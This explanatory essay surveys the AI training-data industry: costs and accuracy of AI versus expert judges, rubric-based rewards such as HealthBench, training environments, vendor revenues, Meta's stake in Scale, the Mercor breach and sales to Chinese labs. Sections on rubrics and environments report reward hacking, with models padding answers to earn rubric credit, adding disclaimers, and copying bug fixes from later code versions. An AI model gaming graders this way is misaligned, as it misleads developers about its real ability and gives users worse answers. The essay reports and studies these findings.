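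That conclusion is a bit generous to the AI, because its mark combined several models, and an average tends to avoid large errors. If two experts give an answer 4 and 8, their average is 6. A cautious judge who gives 6 will be closer to that average than a third expert who gives 8, even if the answer deserved an 8. The experts also agreed only moderately with each other. In other fields, model judges may do worse. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that their agreement with subject experts varied by field and type of task.

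### Why agreement with people is an imperfect test

Disagreement among professionals limits how often the grader can agree with them. Suppose each GDPval comparison has a right answer and everyone's mistakes are independent. Professionals who agree with each other 70.8% of the time would then be right about 82% of the time, and the grader about 74%. Even a perfect grader would agree with a professional only about 82% of the time, because they would disagree whenever the professional was wrong.

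A reward model that predicts human choices more accurately doesn't guarantee a better finished model. In Google's experiment on helpfulness, reward models trained on AI feedback predicted human choices 67.8% of the time, against 76.0% for those trained on human feedback, yet the finished models were about equally good. Google also tested two sets of instructions for its AI labeler on summaries. One set produced a less accurate reward model than the other (74.2% against 77.9%), but raters preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time.

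AI judges may also make the same mistakes. In *TaP*, a project by Tianjin University and Xiaomi, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three PhD students and six models to judge 300 pairs of answers. The students agreed with each other 77 to 80% of the time, and the models 90 to 96%. The models agreed more partly because they are more consistent. But if all the judges made independent mistakes, we would expect about 88% agreement between models based on the students' figures, and the actual average was 93%. The extra 5 points suggest that the models share some biases, and that a lab polling six models gets fewer than six independent opinions. The calculation is rough because the students could declare ties.

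An AI grader may also favor the style of models from its own family. OpenAI's grader agreed less with professionals when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often prefer their own answers. If a lab trained its next model with such a grader, the model would learn to write even more like the grader.

### What $10,000 buys

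A lab pays an estimated $142.50 for an hour of a Mercor expert's time, which gives a price for expert judgments. GDPval implies a lower price of about $45 an hour, because its average task takes 8.63 hours and is worth $391 at typical wages, but that leaves out recruitment costs and the vendor's share. The table uses Google's 2023 prices for the first two rows and assumes that an expert would need three minutes to compare two short summaries.

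| Judge and task | Price per judgment | Judgments for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, short summaries | $0.06 | about 167,000 |
| Ordinary labeler, short summaries | $0.67 | about 14,900 |
| Expert, short summaries (three minutes assumed) | $7.13 | about 1,400 |
| Expert, professional work, at Mercor's rate | $142.50 | 70 |
| Expert, professional work, at typical wages | $45 | about 220 |

How much a lab learns from these judgments depends on their accuracy. If a judge is right with probability a, and mistakes are independent, a rough rule is:

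value of a batch = number of judgments × (2a − 1)²

A judge who guesses is right half the time (a = 0.5), so those judgments have a value of zero. For short summaries, one expert judgment costs as much as 119 AI judgments. By this rule, even an expert who never made a mistake would provide less value per dollar than an AI that was right 55% of the time.

No published price exists for AI judgments of professional work, but the rule gives a break-even price. With the accuracies estimated from GDPval, 82% for a professional and 74% for the AI grader, an AI judgment is worth about 56% as much as an expert's. The AI grader is the better buy if it costs less than about $80 per comparison, or less than about $25 if experts charge typical wages.

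Experts would rarely be worth their price if they differed from AI judges only in accuracy, but the rule assumes that an AI's mistakes are random. If an AI judge consistently rates the more confident answer higher on a certain kind of medical question, buying more of its judgments won't help, just as adding labelers who share a bias wouldn't. A few dozen judgments from a doctor could reveal the problem, but only if they covered those questions.

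### The answer depends on the task

Human feedback adds least where a program or a reasoning model can check the answer. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer, OpenAI's o3-mini got every coding comparison right at its highest setting. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human-guided labels, got 79%. But on knowledge questions, Skywork's model led 77% to 68%. Experts are probably more useful for writing difficult problems with reliable answers than for choosing between solutions.

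Vendors have their best case in professional work. The GDPval grader was worse than professionals, especially at grading output from models in its own family, and a lab could pay experts several thousand dollars to find out where it falls short. But agreement rates don't show that expert feedback trains a better model. Mercor's central claim, that labs need professionals to improve their models, is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

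Safety judgments seem to suit a mix of human and AI feedback. An AI can apply a clear rule cheaply, and Google's results suggest that AI feedback can produce a less harmful model than feedback from ordinary labelers did. Ai2's results suggest keeping people for moderately risky requests, where a lab has to weigh a possible harm against a legitimate use. Neither set of results shows that those people need professional credentials.

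Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges pick a winner even when human labelers are divided, which is a problem when values are contested. The judges also unfairly marked down models for refusing unsafe requests or asking what ambiguous ones meant. Professional credentials don't help with contested values, so a lab would learn more from Prolific's large pool of ordinary people than from Mercor's bankers.

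The claim that AI feedback can't replace human feedback is wrong for ordinary summaries and helpful answers, at least when the humans are ordinary labelers. The claim that models still need some human judgment is well supported, though humans supplied only 6 to 7% of the labels in Microsoft's experiment. Chen's claim that a couple of thousand human examples are worth more than 10 million synthetic ones has not been tested at anything close to that ratio.

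None of these studies came from a labeling vendor. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Skywork all build AI models and would save money if they needed fewer labelers, so their financial interest is the opposite of a vendor's. A vendor with access to thousands of professionals could settle much of the argument by funding the missing experiment and letting outsiders judge the results.

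## Why do labs now buy grading rubrics, training environments and benchmarks?

Labs increasingly hire experts to write down in advance what a grader should look for, rather than to judge finished answers. A nurse or a tax accountant writes a rubric, which lists what a good answer to one particular question must contain, and a model then checks thousands of attempts against it. If the job involves software, the lab may also buy a training environment, which is a copy of that software for the model being trained to practice in.

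Labs wanted rubrics and training environments because their older methods had limits. Preference comparisons reward answers that sound good, and according to *Feeding the machine*, hiring experts to compare answers often just produced answers that sounded more expert. Models that passed accounting exams still picked the wrong cells in a spreadsheet. Verifiable rewards had made OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 good at mathematics and programming, but no program can check whether a consulting report is good. A rubric splits that question into smaller yes-or-no questions that a model can answer, such as whether the report gives the client's market share.

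Labs need many rubrics because most cover only one question, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons can score an answer to any question. People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, containing millions of criteria in total. Workers often spend ten hours or more refining one rubric. At the earlier estimate of $142.50 an hour, a ten-hour rubric costs $1,425, and 100,000 of them would cost $142.5 million. Presumably many rubrics in such an order take less time, or a model drafts them.

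Labs still buy comparisons. Surge's Edwin Chen says the new kinds of data are "almost complementary" to the old ones, and that demand keeps increasing.

### One rubric, from question to reward

In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, the best-known set of rubrics, which tests how well models answer health questions. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark. A question about an unresponsive neighbor has 19 criteria, including checking for a pulse, finding a defibrillator and performing CPR.

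Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, illustrates the scoring with a shorter rubric. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The table applies the rubric to three possible answers:

| Criterion | Points if met | Good answer | Ignores her fear | Ignores her fear and invents a fact |
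|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she may need insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | 22 | 16 | 8 |
| **Score (total ÷ 22)** | | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

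The score is the total divided by all the positive points available. HealthBench uses it to test models, but a lab can also use it as a reward. Suppose a model in training writes four answers: the good one, two that ignore the woman's fear, and one that ignores her fear and invents a fact. Their average score is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.23. By the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, their advantages are 1.31, 0.10, 0.10 and −1.51. Training then makes the good answer much more likely and the one with the invented fact much less likely, and hardly changes the likelihood of the other two.

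All this depends on the grader, for which OpenAI used its GPT-4.1 model. OpenAI compared the model's verdicts with physicians' using macro F1, which scores the grader separately on "met" and "not met" verdicts, by how many of each it finds and how many of its claims are right, and averages the two scores. The simple rate of agreement would have been misleading, because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. Its macro F1 would be only 0.44. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 got 0.709. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with both rates between 55 and 75%. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample of the data and got 0.707.

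The check covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations and that physicians had validated by consensus. Physicians wrote most of the other 48,000 or so criteria each for a single conversation, and agreement on those may be lower.

Even on the 34, physicians split in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing strict or lenient graders would change little. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while true medical uncertainty had no effect. Physicians didn't seem to agree more when they graded within their own specialty, so paying extra for specialists may not make grades more consistent. But the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty, so they could have missed a difference. Most of the disagreement came from the particular case,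 and nothing they tried could predict it.

### Scale trains a model on rubrics

Two months after HealthBench appeared, researchers at Scale published a way to train on rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, started with about 20,000 medical questions that already had reference answers. GPT-4o read each reference answer and turned it into a rubric, labeling every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. One version of the reward was:

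reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Each weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If the rubric has only one criterion, such as whether the final number is correct, this becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

In another version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This version worked best overall. On HealthBench, the resulting model scored up to 31% higher than one trained on marks that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric.

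The more awkward result for vendors comes from a smaller experiment. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which they had the physicians' own rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks given without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks given by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
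| Rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that was given a reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the physicians'. A lab could therefore pay an expert to answer the question once and have a model write the criteria, which should take the expert much less than ten hours. Scale sells expert labor, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

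GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, however. Some of the improvement may have come from learning what GPT-4o-mini would accept.

### How a model can score well and answer badly

One question in Scale's dataset concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a bicarbonate dose of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, with weights that add up to 5.3.

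An answer could calculate the 780 correctly, repeat the patient's details, say that his condition is severe and needs cautious treatment, and then recommend the whole dose at once. It would meet three criteria and score 2.0 points, for a reward of 0.38. An answer that recommends 150 over four hours and adds nothing else would meet the dosing criterion and avoid the pitfall. It would score 1.9 points, for a reward of 0.36, which is less than the reward for the answer with five times the recommended dose.

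A later paper from Scale, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far training exploits such weaknesses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, then had three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regrade the answers. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the scores it gave kept rising after the stronger models' scores had leveled off. Early in the medical training, the three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. GPT-4o-mini had often given credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for a remark that was only on the right topic. Scale had used the same grader in 2025, which is a reason to discount its earlier results somewhat.

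A better training grader kept the rejected share between 15 and 21%, but it couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubrics, but without them they preferred the answers it gave before training on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

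Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' contents caused the problem. About 90% of the weight was for including something and less than 9% for avoiding something. It is fairly easy to list the facts an answer should mention, but much harder to list all the ways it could mislead someone. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and models wrote the rubrics. The rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench are more balanced, but 76% of their weight is still for including things.

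In OpenAI's own tests, physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored 13%, while its o3 model scored 60%. Length may help explain the gap, since completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and busy doctors tend to write less than chatbots.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained on rubrics answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. During training, a small Qwen model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

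The researchers blame adding up points for separate criteria. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the right decision about whether to go to the hospital, and it is far easier to produce. Cutting the answers' length by 42% didn't help, so length alone wasn't the cause. To fix this, they grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This raised the consensus score to 36.8 without lowering the other score, though the model still did worse on the physicians' criteria than before any training. In the acid-blood example, grouping the calculation with the safe dose would deny the dangerous answer credit for its arithmetic, but the short, correct answer would lose its credit too.

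AI judges, not clinicians, gave these scores, and the damage was worst in medicine. For creative and other writing, the judges nearly always preferred the model trained on rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes other remedies, such as repairing faulty rubrics before training or leaving out random criteria at each step so the model never trains on the same list twice.

### Practice in copies of real software

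Labs can use rubrics to grade what a model writes, but an agent that files expense reports also has to click the right buttons. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at labs and at start-ups that build training environments. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the simulated surroundings that respond to them. A task adds an instruction and a grader.

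A training environment might be a copy of Excel, with an instruction to make a pivot table of revenue by region from a sheet of raw data. The model reads the spreadsheet, then clicks and types until it ends the attempt, and a program compares its table with a reference solution. If the tables match, the model receives a reward. The model tries the task many times, and training makes the successful sequences of actions more likely. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. When a task has no single correct result, as with preparing slides from a brief, a model can grade the work with a rubric.

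A good task has to be difficult but not impossible. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from, so buyers want it to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time. With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is:

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 0.73

It is 28% with 16 attempts and 92% with 128. Hard tasks therefore take more computing as well as more of experts' time.

The people Barber and Denain consulted worried most about models cheating. A model asked to fix a bug may find a later version of the code and copy the fix from it. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Another common problem is poorly made software. A lab researcher complained that many environments are buggy imitations of websites, hastily written with AI and useless for training.

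Reported prices vary a great deal:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |
| Whole contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

A lab that bought the expensive copy of Slack with 200 tasks at $1,000 each would pay $500,000, or $2,500 per task. Exclusive rights would raise the total to at least $2 million.

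Vendors argue that buying cheap training tasks wastes money because labs spend so much on the computing to run them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Each task would then use $480 of computing per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells tasks, and its assumptions raise the estimate. The 64 attempts come from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the five-run total to $600. A lab that runs its own model may also pay less than $15 per million tokens. A $2,000 task could then cost more than the computing it uses.

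The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments during the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, excluding the price of the software copies. The report described discussions, not actual spending, but the amount is plausible for a large lab, since Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected computing costs for research and development in 2026 at around $19 billion.

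Labs buy environments partly because building them is tedious. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that copying existing websites takes a lot of routine engineering, which can be slow for labs to do themselves. Vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake can also put a large group of specialists on a project faster than a lab could hire them. Still, one founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house, which saves them the vendor's margin.

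### The market in late 2026

The data vendor Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build.

In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice what it was worth a year earlier. Foody announced that the money would go into tests, training and more environments. Mercor had already bought Deeptune, a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

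| Vendor | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million, gross | First half of 2026 |
| Mercor | $3 billion, annualized gross (estimate) | End of October 2026 |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion, annualized gross, from AI training | 2026 |
| Surge | More than $1 billion | 2024 |
| Scale | $870 million | 2024 |

Sacra's $3 billion estimate implies that customers were paying Mercor about $250 million a month. If Mercor still kept a third of that, as it did in the second quarter, it would keep about $1 billion a year, and its investors valued it at 20 times that amount. The Handshake figure comes from Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Handshake's AI business was running at just $150 million a year in November 2025.

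These figures don't separate rubrics and environments from older products, so they show that labs are buying far more human work, but not how much of the growth comes from the newer products.

### Vendors that write the tests

Vendors also publish benchmarks. Scale's researchers have released tests of long conversations, tool use, research reports, software engineering and professional reasoning. Mercor ranks models on a family of tests called APEX, with separate versions for accounting, software engineering and agents. Surge has audited HellaSwag and LMArena to argue that labs don't know how good their models are.

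Bing Liu, Scale's head of research, has said that the company's tests are also meant to help sell its training data. Foody similarly sees every occupation in the economy as a possible source of orders for Mercor. He writes that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet tested models.

A vendor that sells both the test and the training data can also make its data look more effective than it is. Mercor uses the same network of experts and the same evaluation methods for labs and for ordinary companies. If its accountants write both the practice tasks and the test, a model may improve on the test partly by learning their phrasing and preferences. A fair check would use accountants who had never worked for Mercor.

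It is hard to find a case in which such a test changed what a lab trained on. Liu was describing a strategy rather than an actual sale, and no lab appears to have credited a vendor's benchmark with such a change. Labs can also look for weaknesses themselves, as OpenAI did when it hired physicians for HealthBench and professionals from 44 occupations for GDPval. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1.

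Public tests may still influence labs that don't buy them, because labs don't want to rank near the bottom. Researchers could check this by comparing models' progress on a vendor's published test with their progress on a similar test the vendor kept secret. If scores rose much faster on the published test, labs were probably training for it.

### Did the labs or the vendors lead?

The order of events mostly favors the labs:

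| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Anthropic trains a model using written principles |
| Early 2024 | Scale asks Mercor for engineers because labs want coding data |
| 2024 | OpenAI turns its safety policy into statements that a model checks |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek describes training R1 with verifiable rewards |
| May 2025 | OpenAI publishes HealthBench |
| July 2025 | Scale publishes *Rubrics as Rewards* |
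| September 2025 | The Information reports Anthropic's discussions about environments |
| 2026 | Mercor buys Deeptune |

The timing is only weak evidence that vendors were responding to demand, but their own accounts agree with it. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale trace the use of written criteria as rewards back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI. *Rubrics as Rewards* describes its method as an extension of verifiable rewards and measures its success on OpenAI's benchmark. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor says it saw the market shifting from crowdsourcing to expert work, and that its first big project was for "deep research", an early agent product. Turing, another vendor, moved into training data after OpenAI approached it in 2022. These accounts carry some weight because the companies have good reason to portray themselves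 as pioneers instead.

The best evidence for the vendors' side is the use of Scale's method after July 2025. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which includes work done during an internship at ByteDance, treats it as the standard form of rubric training and uses one of Scale's datasets. This documents a vendor's research influencing published training methods, whereas no one can show that the vendors' arguments against synthetic data had a similar influence. It is not known whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google uses Scale's formula. They already had its main components, and other researchers published a similar method based on checklists, also in July 2025.

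The labs set the general direction, toward written criteria and automatic grading, but vendors probably had more influence over the details. Foody describes deciding which of a consultant's many reports deserve a rubric by listing every industry, every type of consulting within it and every document a consultant might produce. A lab that buys the resulting package accepts many small decisions about what good consulting looks like.

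### Mostly professional skill

Very little of the reported demand is for safe behavior. Barber and Denain list mathematics, coding and office work as the main subjects of training environments, and say coding and office work are growing. Vendors told Dzieza and Field that the most popular fields combine high economic value with answers that are easy to check. Software engineering came first, followed by finance and consulting. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much is spent on safety and how much on skill. Labs may do more of their safety work themselves, as OpenAI's researchers did when they labeled answers for their safety grader.

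Some rubrics cover both competence and safety. About 10% of HealthBench conversations test whether a model recognizes an emergency and sends the user for help, and another 21% test how it handles uncertainty. Telling a worried parent when to go to the hospital, for example, is both competent and safe. But safety criteria can be as easy to exploit as any others. Mahmoud and colleagues found rubrics that gave credit for including a disclaimer, which a model can add to any answer, even a dangerous one.

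Conflicts between values are harder to put in a rubric because training needs a single score. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, told The Verge that reinforcement learning isn't very good at finding solutions "when you have multiple conflicting values that need to coexist". An expert can give points for respecting a patient's wishes and protecting the patient's health, but someone still has to decide how much each should count.

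Environments that labs buy to teach professional skills can also affect a model's behavior. If the grader accepts a bug fix that the model copied from a later version of the code, training rewards the model for cheating, even though the lab only wanted to improve its programming.

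## How have vendor ownership, leaks and secrecy affected the labs' feedback work?

A lab that orders a training environment has to tell the vendor what its model can't yet do. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) describes labs repeatedly placing orders for whatever their models still get wrong. After a year of such orders, the vendor knows a good deal about where the lab's models fail and what the lab wants to fix next.

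Labelers who compare answers may see an unreleased model's output, and experts who write rubrics learn what the lab considers a good answer. Katya, the Mercor worker whose first project ended within days, had joined hundreds of people writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Her next job was to grade a chatbot's conversations with what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practicing their English in Malaysia and Vietnam, according to iFeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

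Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". This secrecy protects the lab if a labeler talks, but it probably makes the feedback worse. OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers could ask its researchers about a confusing case, but a labeler who doesn't know the client's name can't even look up its published rules and has to rely on what the vendor passes along.

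### Meta buys 49% of Scale

In June 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Many of Scale's other customers competed with Meta. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* recounts a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Rival labs feared that their plans and technical details would leak. According to *Feeding the machine*, they also wondered whether they could still trust data from a company so close to Meta. Neither account describes a leak to Meta or tampering with data.

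Scale's competitors benefited immediately. Demand at Handshake tripled overnight, and its AI business grew from 3 to 150 people in five months. Demand also jumped at Turing and at Labelbox, which makes labeling software and had begun supplying experts the year before.

Some of the lost business came back. In September 2025 Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. His statement doesn't show which of them had left entirely and which had only cut their orders. Scale also told The Verge that its data business had grown every month since the deal. Scale needed to reassure its customers when it made both statements.

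After Meta bought its stake in Scale, the labs changed suppliers, but there is little sign that they changed methods. Handshake and the other vendors that gained business sold expert work, but the deal did not start the move from crowds toward experts, because the demand for experts and rubrics was older. Scale had gone looking for software engineers in early 2024, and OpenAI had published HealthBench a month before the deal. The deal helped the new vendors grow faster by sending them customers who already wanted expert work.

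Even after buying half of Scale, Meta kept using other vendors. Five months after the deal, it had a project with thousands of workers at Mercor, one of Scale's main competitors.

The episode is mixed evidence on how much power vendors have over labs. Dagher argues that years of repeat orders have concentrated know-how in a few companies, which makes leaving them too costly, and cites an industry count in which four American vendors hold more than 75% of the market. Scale's customers were still able to leave quickly, because every major lab already used several suppliers and could send them more work. The customers who returned are better evidence for Dagher's view.

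Changing suppliers can affect a model even if the lab's method stays the same. Suppose vendor A's labelers prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, and vendor B's do so 40% of the time. A lab that gets three-quarters of its comparisons from A will see the short answer win 55% of them, and the best-fitting gap in reward will be:

log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 in favor of the short answer

If the lab moves work until B supplies three-quarters of it, the gap becomes 0.20 in favor of the *long* answer, even though the instructions and the formula haven't changed. These numbers are invented, but Meta's Llama 2 researchers found that data from different vendors produced markedly different models.

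A lab can check for this cheaply by having both vendors judge the same pairs. With 48 pairs, the difference in this example would be two standard errors. The check would cost about $3,500 at the $36 per comparison estimated earlier for Mercor's experts. No lab has published such a check from the summer of 2025, so we don't know whether leaving Scale changed any lab's chatbot.

### The Mercor breach

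On March 30, 2026, the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written about a week later, the data allegedly included job candidates' personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and company secrets. Kannegieter stressed that outsiders did not know how much of it was labeled data or information about the labs' methods. The hackers were offering the data for sale, so they had a reason to make it sound valuable.

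Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the breach had exposed how labs develop their models. It had still not resumed work in July, according to a Wired report that 茄子 cites. A year before the pause, other labs had worried about Meta's access to their secrets.

Mercor's other customers apparently stayed, since its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion shortly before the breach to $2 billion in June. Labelers had less choice about the risk, because they had to provide personal information and sit for a recorded interview to be considered for work. Several have sued over the exposure of their data.

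The breach mattered to more than one lab because Mercor serves so many of them. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and younger labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI. Using many vendors doesn't solve the problem either. If each vendor had a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others, a lab with six vendors would face this chance of at least one:

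1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

If a lab split its work among vendors instead of giving them all the same material, each breach would expose less. But a lab that tells vendors less gets worse labels. Graders need the reasons behind a rule to apply it to a case the rule doesn't mention, and those reasons are often what the lab most wants to keep private.

No lab has said that the breach changed its training methods. Kannegieter proposed that the government help vendors with security, as it already helps military contractors.

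### Who does the buying

At OpenAI, a central data team manages relations with vendors, according to Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information. At other labs, individual teams or even single researchers often sign their own contracts. Palazzolo gives Anthropic as an example of a lab that has tried many start-ups. The smaller contracts are worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a new vendor can reach $10 million in annualized revenue fairly quickly.

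The labs haven't published comparisons of these arrangements, so the table gives their likely effects:

| Arrangement | Consistency | Quality | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central data team | Every vendor can get the same instructions and test questions | The buyers may not be the people who train on the data | One team decides what vendors see |
| Separate contracts | Teams may define a good answer differently | Researchers see for themselves whether the data helped | More companies learn something |
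| Several vendors at once | Labelers' habits differ from vendor to vendor | The lab can compare vendors and drop the worst | Each vendor can see only part of the work |
| In-house staff | Labelers can talk to researchers every day | The lab may struggle to hire enough specialists | Fewest outsiders involved |

Most labs seem to combine in-house work with outside vendors. *The Future of Reinforcement Learning Environments in AI Development* quotes Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that "all the big AI labs are building RL environments in-house". Labs still turn to outside specialists because the work is complex. Scale listed xAI as a customer in September 2025, so xAI was also buying at least some of its data.

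Vendors can also hire permanent staff. Handshake employs about 800 experts full-time, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). People who stay in the job can learn a task thoroughly, as OpenAI's busiest WebGPT contractors did. A vendor with permanent staff also trusts fewer strangers with a client's instructions.

How a lab checks the data it buys may matter more than who signs the contract. Z Finance describes an order in China worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through so many subcontractors that the people at the end earned only 1.5 to 3 yuan (less than 50 cents) per item. They labeled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. A buyer who inspected only the first delivery would have found nothing wrong. The chance that three items drawn at random from the whole order would all be good was about 1 in 8,000.

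Chinese labs have become stricter with data vendors, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). They now run ablations, training a model with and without a vendor's data to measure the difference, and they blacklist vendors whose data is poor. Z Finance would go further and give researchers control of the budget, which is an argument for separate contracts.

Ablations are a sensible test, but they can reveal only the improvements a lab measures. If a lab buys only the data that raises its coding score, it may drop a vendor whose labelers were making the model more honest about its mistakes, and it wouldn't notice the loss without a good test of honesty.

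### American vendors and Chinese labs

In August 2026, Forbes reported that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American labeling companies. The estimate is secondhand and covers all kinds of labeling. Two data-labeling entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

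If that estimate is roughly right, the six labs spend an average of $83 million each. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts spending by each leading lab at about $1 billion a year, or twelve times as much. Sales to Chinese customers matter more to some vendors than to others. Roko's Basilisk's newsletter article *The $500M Side Door* reports that AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, while Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. Mercor billed $614 million in the first half of the year, so its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs was less than $12.3 million. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to attract Chinese developers.

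On November 11 the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, to work for Chinese labs. Its evidence was stronger for some companies than for others. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold training environments for software engineering to Alibaba.

Shared vendors can spread practice tasks, grading criteria and experience of what works between labs. Labs don't need a vendor to learn a training formula, because DeepSeek and Scale have published theirs. Forbes reported that ready-made data may save Chinese labs time they would otherwise spend testing training approaches.

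It is less clear how much of that ready-made data originated in another lab's order. Roko's Basilisk describes vendors learning to make rubrics on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then using the same process to make a standard package for several buyers. The article also describes datasets "built for one lab and then resold". Any consultant sells experience gained on earlier projects, but a vendor that resells a dataset might be selling something the first lab thought it had paid to keep. The article doesn't trace any particular lab's criteria to a competitor.

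The founders of Scale and micro1, which compete with Mercor, have criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's Foody rejected the accusation that his company was helping customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

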